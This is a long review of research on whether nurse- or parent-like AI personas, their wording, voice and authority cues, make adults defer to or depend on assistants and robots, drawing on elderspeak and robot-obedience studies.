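# Parental and Caretaker Personas in AI and Their Effect on Adult Deference

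## What a caretaking persona is, and what it means to defer to one

A caretaking persona is a way of presenting an AI system so that it treats its user roughly as a nurse, carer or parent would. The system shows concern for the user's welfare and acts as though it has some authority to tell the user what to do. Care robots, medication apps, voice assistants and general chat assistants can all take on such a persona. This combination of concern and authority is ordinary between a parent and a small child. With adults, it raises the questions of whether the persona makes people more likely to do as the system tells them, and whether it leaves them less in control of their own affairs, or feeling less in control.

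### Warmth and authority

A caretaking persona is one example of a relational role, the social position that an assistant takes towards its user. Other roles include tool, expert and friend. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses a short exchange to show why the role matters. A user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply would look like a fault in a mental-health screening app but a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

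The same authors sort what people expect of a relationship into four functions. Care means meeting another's needs without expecting anything back. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping count. Hierarchy means coordinating people who have unequal authority. Mating covers sexual and romantic partnership. Close friends owe each other care, but neither may give the other orders. A boss may give an employee orders, but their relationship rests mainly on pay. A parent's relationship with a young child combines care and hierarchy. So does a nanny's, because the nanny looks after the child and may discipline it within limits set by a contract with the parents.

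A caretaking persona has two parts, warmth and authority, which correspond to care and hierarchy. Warmth is the user's impression that the assistant wants what is good for them. Authority is the impression that it is entitled to direct them. Psychologists who study human conversation use a similar pair. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* cites more than fifty studies in which behaviour towards other people varied along two axes, one running from connection to disconnection and the other from exerting influence to yielding to it. The match is imperfect, since a pushy stranger exerts influence without being entitled to, but a designer can likewise increase warmth or authority and leave the other alone. An experiment that only compares a "nurse" with a "tool" changes both together, so its results can't show which one caused the effect.

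A persona can seem warm and authoritative even if the AI has neither feelings nor real authority. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems have no feelings, and they note that real authority may require a capacity for moral responsibility, which such systems arguably lack. On that view, an AI that gives orders is like a small girl bossing her older siblings, who may play along but are not obliged to obey. Users can still act as if they were obliged. Earp and colleagues also expect reliably competent systems to gain informal authority whatever people call them. This complicates research, since people may follow a "nurse" simply because its advice has been good.

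A caretaking persona can come from the developer that trains a model, a business that instructs the model to act as a ward nurse, or a user who asks for a mother or just begins to treat a general assistant as one. Different rules apply to each of them. The role can also change. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues) describes how a user might see one assistant as a personal assistant at some times and as an adviser, confidant or coach at others. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI agents that support a person over the long term, calls for any such shift to be explicit and visible to the user. Often the user does not control the shift, because a company can 
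change a persona's character overnight, which a human nurse's employer cannot do to the nurse. When the company behind the companion app Replika updated its software, the companions stopped returning sexual advances, and some users reported harm.

### Compliance, deference, reliance and dependence

Compliance is doing what another asks, whatever one privately thinks of it, while deference is replacing one's own judgment with another's because of who is speaking. A man who takes a pill only to stop his phone buzzing has complied. If he doubts that he needs the pill but takes it because "the nurse" told him to, he has deferred. Counting the pills taken can't distinguish these cases, so a study of deference has to find out why people acted as they did.

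Reliance is counting on a helper for part of a task, as a driver counts on a navigation app in an unfamiliar town. It becomes dependence when the person has difficulty deciding or acting without the helper, as when the driver's phone dies and she can't find her way to her sister's house, a trip she used to make from memory. Ding and colleagues list these possible signs of over-reliance and dependence: fewer attempts to do things independently, distress when the agent is unavailable, and repeated delegation of decisions that the user could reasonably make alone.

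Deference is often sensible. Earp and colleagues give the example of an actor who doubts a director's unconventional staging but follows it anyway. They think this kind of deference serves both sides when each has a stake in the result and is suited to their role, when the instructions are reasonable and ethical, and when the person in charge has earned trust by showing sound judgment and taking responsibility. A patient who follows a competent nurse's advice on how to take an antibiotic benefits from training the patient lacks. So more compliance is not in itself harmful. If a persona leads more people to take tablets they meant to take but would have forgotten, they are better off by their own standards.

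A persona can make deference depend less on the quality of the advice. A human nurse's title is evidence of training and accountability, but calling a chatbot a nurse provides neither. The same model can write a reminder with or without the nurse persona and be equally likely to make a mistake, so any extra compliance the title brings will help when the instruction is right and hurt when it is wrong. Ding and colleagues begin with a case where the instruction could easily be wrong, in which an older adult misses a dose. The person may have forgotten, be confused, be suffering side effects or have decided to refuse the drug. More compliance helps the person who forgot, but it could injure the one with side effects and overrides the one who refused. A trial that measures only doses taken would count greater compliance as a success in all of these cases.

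### One reminder, three roles

Suppose Mr Hale, who is 74, takes a blood-pressure tablet at eight each morning, and one morning the app has no record of it by nine. The invented wordings below all convey the same fact.

| Role | Reminder | Words that carry warmth | Words that carry authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | "8:00 tablet not logged. Log, snooze or skip?" | None | None |
| Nurse | "Good morning, Mr Hale, it's your medication nurse. You haven't had your 8 o'clock tablet. I'd like you to take it now. How are you feeling today?" | "Good morning"; "How are you feeling today?" | "your medication nurse"; "I'd like you to take it now" |
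| Parent | "You've forgotten your tablet again, sweetheart. Take it now, before you do anything else. I only want you to be well." | "sweetheart"; "I only want you to be well" | "again"; "Take it now, before you do anything else" |

The nurse's authority comes from a title and covers only the treatment, while the parent's extends to the rest of the morning without one. The parent's "again" also implies that somebody has been keeping watch. "Sweetheart" is affectionate, but from a parent it also treats Mr Hale as the junior party. "Forgotten" is a guess about why the tablet is still in its box. Only the tool's version offers "skip", which allows that he may have had a reason for not taking it.

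Two further versions would separate the persona's warmth from its authority. "Hope the morning's going well. Your 8 o'clock tablet isn't logged yet, in case that's useful" is warm but has hardly any authority, while "Take your 8 o'clock tablet now" has authority and no warmth. Together with the tool's and the parent's versions, they make up the four conditions an experiment would need. *AI in the Human Loop* provides a precedent for varying the role while keeping the application the same. It presents a single healthcare system in three possible social roles and considers what each means for designers.

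### Why a persona could matter at all

Mr Hale knows that he is reading text from an app, but the wording might still affect him. The main evidence that it might comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and his colleagues began in the early 1990s under the heading "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon reviewed a series of these studies in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers".

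The best-known of the experiments concerns politeness. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party asks. Nass's team had Stanford students learn facts from a computer, take a test on them, and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. One group of ten rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and another group rated it on an identical machine in a different room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The program had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". In other experiments, people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a computer on their own team. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that they did so even when they explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment.

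If people are polite to a text interface, they might well bring some of their expectations of nurses to an AI with a nurse's title. According to social psychology, people use a few limited cues to place an interaction partner in a familiar social category, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) suggests that similar processes can shape how they perceive conversational AI.

Later work has weakened the original claim. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment from the original scripts with 132 people. The average score was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or a different one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new to them and stop once they are used to it. That would fit the mixed record of looser replications, some of which found the effect with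 newer devices. For example, *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) cites a successful replication with voice assistants. But Heyselaar's experiment did not vary novelty, and the paper also raises the possibility that participants assumed the two machines shared data through the cloud and were polite to both. Both averages are close to the "polite" score from 1994, which would fit that possibility, though comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is risky. Either way, the experiment used a desktop program that avoids the word "I", which is very different from an assistant that introduces itself as a nurse.

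A 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz bears more directly on authority. They had 130 students discuss how to rank a list of items for survival in a desert. Every student received scripted replies, but some believed that the replies came from a computer program and others that they came from a student next door. Those who believed they had a human partner made about four times as many remarks that dealt with the relationship itself, such as compliments, orders, concessions and insults (11.9 on average, against 2.8). Half the students read commands such as "Put it higher", and half read the same advice as a tentative suggestion. Commands from a supposed human provoked advice and orders in return, and assertive students turned hostile. Commands from a supposed computer made no significant difference to how students wrote back.

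This result may mean that a machine's commands carry no social force, in which case an authoritative persona should have little effect. Or it may mean that a machine's orders provoke less reactance, the psychological term for resistance to a request that feels like a threat to one's freedom, than a bossy stranger's do. People might then oppose a machine's orders less than a person's. The analysis examined what the students wrote, not whether they followed the advice, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

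When asked directly, people reject much of the caretaking role for AI. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine a superintelligent AI ten years from now and rate how each party ought to behave in seven kinds of relationship. Respondents often resisted applying norms of care to the AI, and in nearly every relationship they wanted the human to keep at least equal authority, even when the human was a student and the AI was the teacher. The survey did not include parent and child or nurse and patient; the closest relationship was mental-health provider and patient. A larger limitation is that it recorded what people consider proper, which may differ from how they act. Nass's participants treated computers socially even though they denied that computers deserved it.

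The evidence is also old. The original studies typically involved one sitting with a computer that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* points out, whereas current chatbots adapt to a user and carry information from one conversation to the next. A persona's influence might grow or fade over months of such contact. It is reasonable to expect that role cues can affect behaviour, but experiments on desktop computers don't show how large the effect is with current chatbots.

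### From a cue to dependence

If a caretaking persona does reduce an adult's control, it probably does so in steps. A cue, such as the word "nurse" or the phrase "take it now", leads the user to see the AI as a caretaker, which makes them more likely to comply. Repeated compliance weakens the user's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. The user then makes fewer decisions alone, loses practice at making them, and comes to depend on the AI.

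Any of these steps can fail. A user may treat the label "nurse" as decoration, and many people obey an alarm clock without feeling less in control of their lives. The sense of agency can also be low without a caretaker. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports two studies in which people gave a computer an instruction and had no prereflective feeling of agency (the immediate kind, before any thought about who caused what) over the final outcome. A low agency score with a nurse persona is therefore hard to interpret without a plain tool for comparison. Causation might also run the other way, with people who already find decisions hard seeking out a parental assistant.

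Most of the evidence tests only one link in the chain. Obedience experiments usually end once the participant obeys or refuses, and laboratory measures of agency cover a few seconds around an action. Ding and colleagues found the same gap in public benchmarks for personal AI agents, which mostly test isolated abilities. They also found no standard long-term test of how relationships with AI companions develop or how users recover from harmful dependence. Obeying a robot nurse once in a laboratory shows compliance, but learning whether any later link in the chain had changed would take months of observation.

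## How voice and wording make an assistant sound like a parent or a nurse

A caretaking persona can only affect people through cues they hear or read, and most of what researchers know about these cues comes from human carers. Some people use elderspeak, which is simplified, sing-song or over-familiar speech, with older adults. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) gives the example of a carer helping someone to dress: "Okay sweetheart, we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" The sentence contains an endearment ("sweetheart"), a "we" that means "you", and a tag question ("aren't we?"). The carer would probably also say it in a high, exaggerated pitch.

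Caporael's *The Paralanguage of Caregiving* (1981) found that more than 22% of the sentences recorded in a nursing home were baby talk. Carers' ratings of a resident's characteristics did not predict how much baby talk that resident received, which suggests that the carers weren't simply adjusting to individual needs. Caporael also filtered the recordings so that listeners heard the tone without the words. Listeners took the filtered baby talk for speech to children, even when the carer had been talking to an adult. They rated it more positively than the carers' conversation with each other, but rated the carers' other speech to residents negatively. Caporael proposed that baby talk conveys affection and that the other speech to residents, an "institutional" register, is what promotes dependency.

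In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 German patients, aged 82 on average, two videos of the same care scene, one with a nurse speaking neutrally and one with the nurse using elderspeak. Forty patients preferred the neutral version and one preferred elderspeak. On a five-point scale, the average score for self-determination was 4.5 with neutral speech and 2.2 with elderspeak, and the score for dependence rose from 1.7 to 3.5. Eleven patients called the elderspeak cold or inappropriate, while 19 called the neutral speech warm or friendly. However, the patients were imagining how they would feel, and seeing the two versions one after the other may have made the difference seem larger.

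### Dependence and resistance

The usual explanation for elderspeak is the communication predicament model, which goes back to *Psycholinguistic and social psychological components of communication by and with the elderly* (Ryan, Giles and colleagues, 1986). *Attention to Elderspeak* (Nagamine, 2026) describes it as a feedback loop. A younger person notices signs of age or frailty, assumes the older person is less competent, and speaks more simply. The older person feels demeaned and withdraws, resists or begins to act dependently. That behaviour seems to confirm the younger person's assumption.

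Ryan, Hummert and Boich (1995), in *Communication Predicaments of Aging*, organised their later review around two purposes of communication between generations, respect and caring. They argued that a focus on caring for frail people can lead to "over parenting" and to behaviour that supports dependency. If they are right, warmth can encourage dependence even without commands, so a designer could not make a caretaking persona harmless just by removing them. *Expanding the conversation* objects that the model offers no guidance on how to break the cycle and neglects the wider environment. The model also describes conversation between people. An assistant that simplified its language whenever a user mentioned being 74 could set off the same cycle, but only if users took its wording as personally as they take a nurse's.

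There is more direct evidence for resistance than for dependence. Pedagogy Education's *Elderspeak Communication* summarises a 2009 study in which Kristine Williams and colleagues analysed 80 video recordings of nursing staff helping 16 residents with dementia. Residents were most likely to resist care after elderspeak, less likely after silence, and least likely after normal talk. García reports that resistance was about twice as likely after elderspeak as after normal talk. The study was observational, so it could not establish cause. Staff may, for instance, slip into baby talk when a resident is already becoming upset. Elderspeak is also hard to avoid. In *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (2021), Shaw, Ward and colleagues found that it made up 28.7% of nursing staff's speaking time with patients who had dementia and occurred in 96.6% of the 88 encounters.

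A randomised trial gives firmer evidence. *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) describes how researchers randomly assigned 13 nursing homes either to staff training in using less elderspeak or to a control group. Training reduced elderspeak, and residents' resistance fell most where elderspeak fell most. On average, elderspeak dropped by 13.6 percentage points from 34.6%, and resistance by 15.3 points from 35.7%. The evidence that less elderspeak lowered resistance is weaker than the evidence that training reduced elderspeak, because researchers randomised only the training, and trained staff may also have become gentler or more patient. Even so, the results should discourage designers who hope a motherly voice will produce obedience. They come from people with dementia during hands-on care, though, which is very different from an adult getting a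 reminder on his phone.

### Pitch, pace and loudness

Those studies treat elderspeak as a single style. *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) examined its attributes separately, using a scheme of 11 that includes directives, endearments, tag questions, exaggerated praise and exaggerated prosody (the melody and stress of speech). Thirty-one older adults listened to 41 clips of nursing staff with hospital patients and rated each from 1 to 5. Neutral clips averaged 1.7 for patronising and 4.0 for respectful. Every attribute except exaggerated praise made speech sound significantly more patronising and less respectful. The effects were moderate, and clips with the most patronising attribute averaged 2.9 for patronising, just below the middle of the scale. *The Iowa Coding Scheme for Elderspeak (ICodE)*, which introduced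 the scheme, also linked eight of the attributes to rejection of care by people with dementia.

Exaggerated pitch is probably the strongest sign that someone is speaking as if to a child. The Association for Psychological Science's *Baby Talk is Universal* describes how adults raise their pitch and slow down for infants whatever language they speak, so most listeners know the pattern. García argues that exaggerated pitch changes how people interpret everything else. Short sentences in a normal tone sound like help with a task, while the same sentences in a sing-song voice suggest that the speaker thinks the listener is incapable. The ratings Shaw and colleagues collected support this only in part. Exaggerated prosody made praise and laughter sound more patronising but made clips with short words sound less so. García also cites studies in which older listeners found exaggerated prosody supportive.

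García cites evidence that slow speech can help comprehension. In Hu, Qu and colleagues' *Polite or Direct?* (2022), older adults who tried a smart display associated its slow pace with politeness, and one said that it "was not pushing". Loudness is harder to judge because Friedland and colleagues' video combined it with slow, overemphasised speech, and the Iowa scheme doesn't count it separately.

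### Commands and suggestions

Directives from a nurse sound patronising, but the evidence for voice assistants is less clear. Hu and colleagues built two versions of a health application for a smart display, based on politeness theory, which holds that people want to be approved of and not imposed on. The direct version used plain instructions such as "Tell me your rating from one to five". The polite version softened them, as in "Let's begin the lesson now?" Sixty-four people rated the phrasings online, and then 15 adults aged 61 to 86 used each version at home for five days.

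Participants rated how demanding the system sounded, how obliged they felt to do what it asked, and whether they felt out of control of it. The combined score was 2.9 for the polite version and 3.1 for the direct one, not a significant difference, and participants completed 74% of their daily tasks with both. But they hardly noticed the change in wording, scoring the polite version 6.9 out of 7 for politeness and the direct version 6.7, so the study provides little evidence about blunter commands. With only 15 participants, it could also have failed to detect a small effect. One participant told the researchers "I was doing it for you," acknowledging that the tasks came from them rather than the system.

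Only one participant complained about the direct version's commanding manner. The same person compared listening to its voice with "reading the bedtime story to the kid before she goes to sleep", the closest any user came to describing a parent, and described the polite version as a friend. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that people who enjoy an assistant's care may not accept its authority.

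Politeness might even increase compliance, perhaps because a suggestion gives people less to resist than an order. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which healthcare robots were more likely to improve patients' compliance when they spoke and gestured politely.

### "We", endearments and praise

Friedland and colleagues' elderspeak video included the line "Have we taken our tablets yet?", and a little over half of the patients picked out the "we" when describing what was different. Older raters in the Iowa research found this use of "we" patronising. Yet Hu and colleagues used "let's" as a politeness strategy because it presents the activity as shared. The difference may be how much of the activity is really shared. A nurse who is about to help with a sweater has some reason to say "we", but an app has no part in taking the tablets. Similarly, *Words and Language Matter* argues that tag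 questions don't invite a reply and only create an illusion of choice.

Endearments can combine warmth with authority. In *Honey, Sweetie, Dearie*, Kristine Williams says that elderspeak can be controlling and "kind of bossy", and that words like "honey" soften the message. On this view, "sweetheart" makes an order easier to give, though people don't always accept it more readily. In KFF Health News' *The New Old Age*, a 92-year-old veteran replied "What, are we getting married?" when his aide said, "Let me help you, sweetheart."

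Reactions to endearments vary more than reactions to elderspeak as a whole. Nagamine describes research in assisted living in which some residents found endearments positive or neutral and others found them childish. Patients in Friedland and colleagues' study said their reactions depended on the region, on trust and on how long they had known the nurse. An assistant that says "my dear" on the first day has no such history with the user. It might build something similar after a year of daily use, though no study described here followed anyone for that long.

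An endearment may affect how people who overhear it see its target, whether or not the target likes it. In *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, Balsis and Carpenter asked 188 observers to judge both people in conversations that included elderspeak. The observers viewed both the speaker and the recipient negatively, regardless of whether the two were related. A smart speaker that talks down to Mr Hale in front of his neighbours could lower their opinion of him.

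Praise was the exception in the Iowa ratings. Exaggerated praise alone did not sound significantly more patronising than neutral speech, but it did when the speaker also used exaggerated prosody. Hu and colleagues' display gave the message "Well done!" after a lesson to meet the user's wish for approval. A "well done" in plain text is therefore probably one of the safer caretaking cues, though a synthetic voice could make it sound patronising.

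### Certainty

An assistant can also gain authority by sounding sure of itself. Research on "powerful" speech, which has few hedges, hesitations and questioning intonations, grew out of studies of courtroom testimony. In a 1978 experiment by Bonnie Erickson and colleagues, students heard or read the same evidence in two styles and found the witness more credible when the testimony used powerful speech. Hu and colleagues cite a study that used linguistic cues to make an informational robot seem more expert. Neither result establishes an effect on compliance, because people can believe a speaker without doing what the speaker asks.

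The courtroom findings are also hard to apply to care. Softeners may weaken a witness, but they are common in elderspeak. García lists minimisers such as "just" among its typical features, and in one hospital exchange he reproduces, a carer tells a patient in pain to "just relax". The carer has control over the patient's body, so this is an instruction. The effect of a softener depends on who is speaking, and a designer can't remove a nurse persona's authority by adding a few hedges.

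### Formality

*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (Chin, Desai and colleagues, 2023), a study from the period of scripted assistants, tested how formal wording changes the role people see in a voice assistant. Thirty-four middle-aged adults (50 to 64) and 24 older adults (65 to 80) spent about an hour in the study room of a simulated home, where a smart speaker called RAVA guided them through tablet games and asked what they thought of the games. Participants learned only afterwards that a researcher in another room had chosen RAVA's replies from a script. Half of each age group heard a formal version and half an informal one, in the same synthetic female voice.

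Participants then completed the phrase "RAVA is like a ...". Older adults tended to compare the formal version to professionals, such as librarians and teachers, and the informal one to people close to them. One said "my aunt Dorothy", and others mentioned a spouse, a sister or a big brother who always listens. The wording made no such difference to the middle-aged group. Older adults were also more willing to keep using the informal version, especially those who scored low on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes friendliness and warmth.

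A few changes in a script were therefore enough to make an assistant seem like a family member instead of a librarian, although the examples Chin and colleagues give include no mother, father or nurse. The changes did not significantly affect how much people trusted or liked RAVA, or how intelligent they thought it was. The study did not measure whether people became more inclined to follow instructions. All participants were in a research setting where RAVA's job was to give instructions, which Chin and colleagues acknowledge may have lent it a sense of authority.

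The scripts also differed in more than formality. The formal RAVA said it would "instruct" participants and told them "You shall play", while the informal one offered to "guide" them and said "We will play". The formal version was more commanding as well as more distant, and either difference could have made participants think of teachers. The informal version was also not very informal. In a separate check, 145 people rated its formality 4.0 on a seven-point scale, the midpoint, compared with 5.3 for the formal version.

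Other work cited by Chin and colleagues suggests that formal chatbots seem less warm but may be trusted more. In one study, people described an informal chatbot as "friendly" and "warm" and a formal one as "boring". In another, people trusted formal chatbots with more sensitive personal information. A nurse persona might benefit from both styles, which may be why real nurses switch between them.

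### The gender of the voice

Listeners also draw conclusions from whether a voice sounds male or female. In experiments that Nass and Moon reviewed, people found praise from a computer more convincing when its voice was male, but considered a female-voiced computer the better teacher about love and relationships. If those stereotypes persist, a female voice would make an assistant seem more caring and less authoritative, though the experiments did not test obedience. Chin and colleagues used only a female voice, so their study can't be used to compare the two. That voice may have encouraged participants' comparisons to aunts and sisters, although they also mentioned brothers and a butler.

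Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, the best-known commercial assistants, launched in the United States with female voices and feminine personas. They did work that people associate with secretaries and housekeepers, such as keeping a calendar or adding milk to a shopping list. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after Siri's reply to a sexist insult, argued that such assistants reinforce an image of women as obliging helpers. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose a voice instead.

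This criticism is about servants more than mothers. A servant persona can be as warm as a parental one, but it takes orders instead of giving them. Participants in Chin and colleagues' study named Rosey, the robot maid from *The Jetsons*, among other fictional characters. A female voice fits either role, so the persona's authority has to come from what the assistant says.

### Selectable personalities and elderspeak in AI

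Some chat assistants now let users choose these cues. In November 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT users personalities with names such as "Professional", "Friendly" and "Candid", and the following month it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The personality names describe a manner of speaking and don't imply authority over the user. But warmth alone may affect how much people rely on an assistant's advice, and users can still ask the assistant, in one sentence, to act like a stern nurse or a fussing mother.

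Developers of AI for older people have begun to treat elderspeak as a fault. *GrandGuard* (2026), which proposes safety rules for chatbots that older people use, prohibits content that addresses them "as if they were toddlers or pets" and names elderspeak as an example. The same policy covers slurs and expressions of disgust at ageing bodies. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) treats elderspeak more leniently. Its scoring guide for training AI caregivers deducts one point for elderspeak, two for unwarranted certainty and, with a few exceptions, three for agreeing with a patient's false claim, such as having taken a pill.

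Both documents record what developers think an AI should avoid. Few tests appear to exist of how older adults respond when an AI speaks to them this way, so the case for the rules still rests mainly on research with human nurses. The scoring guide is also narrow, since its elderspeak item covers repeated pet names, infantilising vocabulary and diminutives, and explicitly allows a single warm "dear". An AI caregiver could tell Mr Hale "We're going to take our tablet now, dear, aren't we?" and lose no points under that item.

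## Whether people obey robots that are put in charge

A few changes of wording can make an assistant seem like a librarian or an aunt, but people may recognise the role without obeying the assistant. Most experiments on obedience to machines have used robots, and most have cast the robot as an experimenter, coach or guide, with authority but little or no warmth. They therefore test mainly the authority in a caretaking persona.

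### Carrying on with a dull task

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the earliest of these experiments, run at the University of Manitoba. Participants renamed computer files from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to supply data for a machine-learning system. Half worked under a human experimenter, played by a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the others under Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. The researchers told everyone three times that they could leave at any time.

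If someone tried to leave, the experimenter used up to four prods, modelled on the ones Stanley Milgram used in the 1960s to press people to give what they believed were electric shocks. The mildest was "Please continue. We need more data" and the firmest was "The experiment requires that you continue". Anyone who still insisted could leave.

Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes under the human, compared with 46% under the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken, though they had kept renaming files.

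It is unclear how much of the 46% was due to the robot, because the experiment had only these two conditions. It didn't test how many people would have stayed if nothing had prodded them, or if the robot had made the same remarks without being in charge. The robot also got its authority from the researchers, who introduced it as a highly advanced machine that they were testing for the engineering department. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes their suggestion that participants may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person. Similarly, if Mr Hale takes his tablet when "the nurse" in his medication app tells him to, he may be obeying his doctor rather than the app.

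In *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), the Manitoba group extended the experiment to other machines, including a disc-shaped robot and a computer server with lights and sound. About half of the participants again continued after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor people's beliefs about whether it was acting on its own made a detectable difference. The researchers suggested that perceived authority might matter more.

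Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland repeated the file-renaming task in a study published in 2025, using the larger humanoid robot Pepper. The gap was narrower, with 63% obeying the robot and 75% obeying the human. This may be partly because the prods worked differently, as any pause of more than ten seconds triggered one. People working under the robot renamed fewer files on average (224, compared with 355 under the human) and took longer over each one (82 seconds, compared with 23). A few people who had nearly stopped working probably raised the average time per file, because a slowdown that large across the whole group should have reduced the number of files much more.

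An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), found no difference between obedience to a robot and obedience to a professor. Either a robot or a professor told participants, 20 in each group, to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. Nearly everyone in both groups obeyed, which would make a difference hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that robots and professors have equal authority.

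### Humanlike robots and tall robots

If a machine's authority comes from human social life, a more humanlike machine might have more authority. Haring and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* by having people search blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach called Alex gave feedback. Participants could press a button to move from practice to a test whenever they felt ready, but the first four times they pressed it, the coach urged them to keep practising. The fifth press ended the session. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first press and the fifth.

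Sixty civilians practiced with one of three coaches: a human, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). The coach was either in the room or on live video. People kept practicing for 21.5 minutes on average with the human and a little under 10 with each robot, a very large difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. The humanlike Nao did no better than the Roomba. People practiced somewhat longer with a coach in the room than with one on video (15.6 minutes against 11.7), but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

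A second study tested 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The cadets complied with the human for 27.6 minutes and with the robots for between 7.8 and 11.4 minutes. They complied with Baxter for the shortest time, though the robots did not differ significantly from each other. The cadets' times were close to the civilians', so military training did not appear to make people more obedient to a robot.

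Haring and colleagues consider ten minutes a non-trivial amount of compliance, but it comes to about two and a half minutes for each of the four prods. Participants also believed that they were about to take a test, so practising a little longer was in their own interest, and no group practised without a coach to show how long people would have continued anyway. The finding that people complied more with the human coach is more convincing, because both kinds of coach used the same scripted statements and the human had no better advice to offer. Several participants complained that the coaching was not much use, and Haring and colleagues suggest that this may have undermined the robots' authority while ordinary social pressure protected the human's.

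People can comply more with a shorter robot than a taller one, although they tend to comply more with taller people. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic table into a room where 44 students were waiting for course credit after an experiment. The table carried a tablet inviting them to answer 300 voluntary questions. About as many students picked up the tablet when the table was 95 centimetres tall as when it was 132, but they answered more questions for the shorter table. Faber and colleagues also cite a study of telepresence robots, which carry a remote person's voice and image. In that study, the remote person had less authority when the robot was shorter than the listener. Height seems to help when a human is speaking through the robot, but it may not when the robot itself is making the request.

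### A robot experimenter and a robot assistant

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) compared a robot in charge with the same robot in a humbler role, which none of the experiments above did. The study used a Pepper robot and 32 adults. For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter. It called them into the room, told them to sit down and ran the session alone. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper.

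The tasks were hard tests of memory and attention. Participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far the final answer had moved towards the suggestion. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, while the experimenter was about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women. The overall drop in persuasiveness from helper to experimenter is large, but with only 16 participants per role, the difference between men and women is based on very few people.

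The study also separated formal authority from real authority. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* explains that formal authority comes from a role, while real authority comes from control over things such as money. Saunderson's examples of formal authority are a boss, a teacher and a parent. With every participant, Pepper offered rewards for correct answers in one round and imposed penalties for wrong answers in another. It was more persuasive when offering rewards.

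The two roles differed in more than authority, however. A human researcher vouched for Pepper when it was the helper, but not when it was the experimenter. Saunderson watched people walk in, look around for a person and spend up to two minutes visibly uncomfortable. Some of them may have discounted Pepper's advice because the situation was strange rather than because the robot was in charge. A third condition, in which a human introduced Pepper as the participant's supervisor and then left, would have helped to separate these explanations.

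### More compliance with less perceived authority

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) tried to give a robot authority without giving it a title. They reasoned that people might respect a robot that seemed unusually capable or seemed to have a human behind it. They asked 11 researchers how they avoid giving that impression when secretly operating a robot, then designed a robot that did the opposite.

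In the study, 942 people in Taiwan watched a video of the robot Pepper guiding a visitor around a museum. In one version, Pepper holds an open-ended conversation, replies after irregular delays, keeps adjusting its path and comments on what the visitor is doing even when Pepper is facing away. In the plainer version, it gives short, prompt answers and moves in straight lines. After watching one version, participants imagined being the visitor and said yes or no to four requests from the robot: to fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen to robot research and listen to an advertisement.

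People agreed to slightly more of the conversational robot's requests, on average 3.53 out of four against 3.42 for the plain one. Yet they felt less "presence of an authority" with it, rating this 3.87 out of 7 against 4.09. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, each accounting for around half of one per cent of the variation between people. Most of the extra agreement came from the advertisement, which 464 of 470 people agreed to hear from the conversational robot and 432 of 472 from the plain one. This may have more to do with conversation than authority, since people who have watched a robot chat pleasantly may not mind listening to it a little longer.

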